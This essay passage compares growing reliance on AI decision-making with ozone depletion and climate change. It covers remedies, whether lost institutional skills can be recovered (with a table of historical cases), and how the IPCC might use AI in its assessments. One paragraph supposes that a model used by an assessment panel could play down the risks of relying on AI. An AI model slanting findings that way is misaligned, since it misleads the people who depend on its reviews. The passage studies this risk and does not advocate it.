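Views about which losses matter can also change. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, worries that AI systems could still be applying the values of 2026 in 2050, after people's moral views have changed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most human intellectual work.) A periodic assessment that keeps the same questions has a milder form of this problem. Its editions can be compared, but they continue to reflect what its first authors thought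 was worth asking.

### Many causes and few ready substitutes

The 1987 Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons. The list has grown, but the ozone-depleting substances on it all act by releasing chlorine or bromine. Governments could remove most of the cause by controlling a limited set of products.

Engineers can sometimes analyse a complicated technology in a similarly bounded way. Jackson and colleagues describe the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of *fault trees* to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Analysts start with an event they want to avoid, such as damage to a reactor core, and work back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a meltdown required two independent failures, with chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, the chance of a meltdown would be 1 in 5,000.

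This requires analysts to specify the possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts cannot do this for the most advanced AI systems, because these have general-purpose abilities and operate in open-ended settings. Delegation is not their main subject, but its failures are at least as hard to specify, since the same model can draft a law, rank tenants and advise someone on a divorce. Sienicki and Sienicki add that badly aligned systems, harmful use, organisational failure and competition may each need different safeguards, and that blocking one route to catastrophe may leave others open.

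However, a reviewer can notice growing dependence without a complete list of its causes. If staff can no longer do their work without AI, a test will reveal it whether the cause is competition, poor training or persuasive marketing. The variety of causes is a bigger problem for governments choosing a remedy, because a rule that works for a hospital may do nothing for a bank.

Competition also makes remedies harder. CFCs brought in roughly 2% of DuPont's revenue in the late 1980s, so the company could give them up and remain profitable, whereas delegation is the product many AI companies sell. Their customers also have much more at stake than refrigerator makers had. Suppose two firms each have costs of 100, including 60 in wages. If one uses AI to cut its wage bill by a third, net of the AI's cost, its total costs fall to 80. The other must find similar savings, charge more or accept lower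 profits. Sahoo expects public institutions to face similar pressure and to start treating human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck.

Substitutes for AI decisions are also less convenient than substitutes for ozone-depleting coolants. A refrigerator with a new coolant still kept food cold, and its owner had little reason to notice the change. The obvious substitute for a decision by AI is a decision by a person, but buyers often choose AI to avoid paying a person to decide.

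There may be better substitutes in the way people use AI, such as using a chatbot that gives guided hints, as in the Turkish school experiment. Other safeguards would noticeably reduce the time AI saves. An office whose staff worked without AI one day a month would lose that saving on about 5% of working days. A firm might refuse to do this alone but accept it if the law required the same of its competitors.

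Few such substitutes exist today, but the same was true of many uses of CFCs before 1987, so their absence is weak evidence that they can't be developed. Fossil fuels are a less encouraging parallel. They too have a vast range of uses, and countries fear that cutting back alone will help their rivals. Solar panels and batteries became cheap enough to compete in many places only after decades of subsidy and research, while emissions kept rising.

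### Whether people can recover what they lose

Once CFC-11 emissions stop, half of the gas in the air disappears in about 36 years (assuming a lifetime of 52 years), even if governments do nothing more. The ozone layer then largely recovers on its own.

Climate change is much harder to reverse than ozone depletion. Some of the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the air for thousands of years, and nobody can bring back an extinct species. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, lists how far some warming might be reversible among the critical questions for the next IPCC reports. Delegation to AI may resemble climate change more closely than ozone depletion in this respect.

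Lost skills are a further complication, because people usually learn skills from others who have them. Suppose an office needs 100 trained officials, and each official can train one more a year. If 50 are left, the office can recover in one year. If 5 are left, it needs five years. If none are left, it cannot recover without outside help. In the simple model of a gas from the first section, nature removes the same share of the stock every year, but the rate of recovery from dependence on AI may fall as the dependence grows.

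Sahoo makes the most pessimistic version of this argument. Each crisis draws money and analysts away from long-term work, and experts leave. Below some threshold, an institution would have to rebuild its abilities while competing for resources with AI systems that already do the job. Sahoo argues that no institution following ordinary incentives would pay for this, so the loss becomes permanent. In Sahoo's simulation, this happens in 15–20 years, or in 25–35 years with common safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions.

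Those dates depend on equations that Sahoo chose to represent the process, and nobody has tested them against the history of any institution. Sahoo also proposes protecting budgets for long-term work and reserving a class of decisions for human deliberation, so even on this account prevention remains possible.

History includes both permanent losses and recoveries:

| Case | What people lost | What happened next |
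|---|---|---|
| Greece, after about 1200 BC | Writing, which palace clerks had used for records | Greeks wrote again some 400 years later, in a new alphabet |
| Rome, from AD 14 | Citizens' effective choice of magistrates | Never restored, although emperors went on appointing consuls until 541 |
| Chile, 1973 | Elected government | An elected president took office in 1990 |
| US nuclear weapons programme, 1990s | The ability to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank | Recovered in the late 2000s, after years of work |
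| US Naval Academy, by the 2000s | Teaching in navigation by the stars | Resumed in 2015 |

Five chosen cases cannot show how often recovery happens, but they suggest that it may depend on how much knowledge or memory of the earlier state survives. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching navigation by the stars, so the knowledge was still available. Chileans voted Augusto Pinochet out after about 15 years of dictatorship, when most adults could remember elections and the old parties still had members. The historian Tacitus remarked that, by the time Augustus died in AD 14, hardly anyone was left who had seen the Roman Republic.

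Fogbank falls between the two. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make the material, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The agency spent about $69 million solving the production problems. It succeeded because it had a large budget and a strong reason to try. A town council whose staff no longer knew how to assess benefit claims might have neither the money nor the motive.

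AI could make recovery easier than it was in any of these cases. A model that can do a job can often explain it, and could train new officials long after the last experienced one had retired. This would help an office that wanted to take its work back from the AI. It would be less reliable if the supplier had raised its prices or withdrawn its service, because the office would depend on that supplier for the training too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can also recover without reproducing today's institutions, just as the Greeks regained writing without the palaces.

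### Assessors who use AI themselves

A panel on delegation that used AI to read studies and draft chapters would depend on the technology it was assessing, and usually on the companies that sell it. Climate scientists have used computers for decades, but to study the atmosphere, not the computers themselves. If a model tended to play down the risks of relying on AI, the panel could repeat that bias in its findings. Checking it with a second model might not help if both had learned from similar material.

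The IPCC has begun to consider how it should use AI. Its plans for a workshop on assessment methods, published by the UK government, include recommendations on how to build AI into assessments. The background paper, IPCC (2026), covers AI as part of the current state of assessment methods, though the IPCC has not endorsed it. Carbon Brief lists the use of AI among the subjects of the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. The resumed session in December was to deal only with the timetable and the budget.

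In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Holly Jean Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write that the IPCC might use AI to find studies, assess them and explain the finished reports. All four have roles in the current IPCC cycle, and one, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of the group on limiting climate change. They point out that any comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of member governments, which have not managed to agree even on a timetable.

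The four scenarios vary in how much work AI does and how far people trust it. In one, AI agents search the literature and update draft chapters, and authors become expert checkers. In another, people trust AI so much that interest groups produce rival "shadow" reports from the same studies. In a third, scientists distrust AI and limit its use. In the fourth, distrust of AI provokes a public backlash against assessments that involve it. The scenarios are thought experiments and don't show which outcome is likely.

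Buck and colleagues' most important argument is that the IPCC produces not only a summary of research but also a shared understanding that hundreds of scientists and nearly 200 governments can use in negotiations. AI might produce a better summary and still weaken that understanding, because much of it comes from the arguments people have while writing. The same problem applies to the IPCC's calibrated language, in which "high confidence" expresses the judgement of a team of authors. If a model generated the phrase and tired authors left it in, readers would wrongly think that experts had weighed the evidence.

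Readers could also get different accounts of the same finding. Buck and colleagues imagine two officials who ask a chatbot about melting permafrost and get subtly different answers. They regard this variation as fundamental to how current systems work. A developer can reduce it by fixing the system's settings, but officials who word their questions differently may still get different answers. Governments may also bring AI to the approval sessions. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues note in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, that American or Chinese systems may influence the results of the delegations that use them.

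The case for using AI is nonetheless strong, especially for a panel that has to keep up with AI. Buck and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can complete systematic reviews in hours instead of months, and a survey in which non-native English speakers needed up to 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them. Translation and drafting tools could help more people take part, and a ban might mainly protect native speakers and well-staffed universities. Tandon (2026) reports in *Experts*, from interviews with ten specialists, that climate scientists already use AI in their research, so it would also be hard to keep AI out of the evidence.

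Christian Buck and 15 colleagues tested AI on an assessment of a climate topic (*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, 2026). The AI helped keep the text consistent and well presented, but it produced less than half of the report, and experts had to expand and correct its work substantially. Models have improved since February 2026, so AI could probably write more of such a report now, but experts would then have more text to check.

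AI may also reduce the time needed to answer each review comment while increasing the number of comments. The IPCC's last physical science report received about 320 comments per author. At 15 minutes a comment, each author would need 80 hours to answer them. If AI drafted the replies and the author spent three minutes checking each one, the total would fall to 16 hours. But if reviewers also used AI and sent ten times as many comments, it would rise to 160 hours, twice the original workload. An author short of time would then be tempted to stop checking the replies.

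A panel can catch some AI errors by checking a sample of studies. If an AI system misrepresented one study in 50, authors who read 100 randomly chosen studies for themselves would have an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. Sampling would not reliably catch an error of emphasis that ran through the whole draft. To catch that, a second team would have to assess the same question without AI and compare its conclusions. The panel could rotate this task among its chapters, which would also show whether its members could still do the work unaided.
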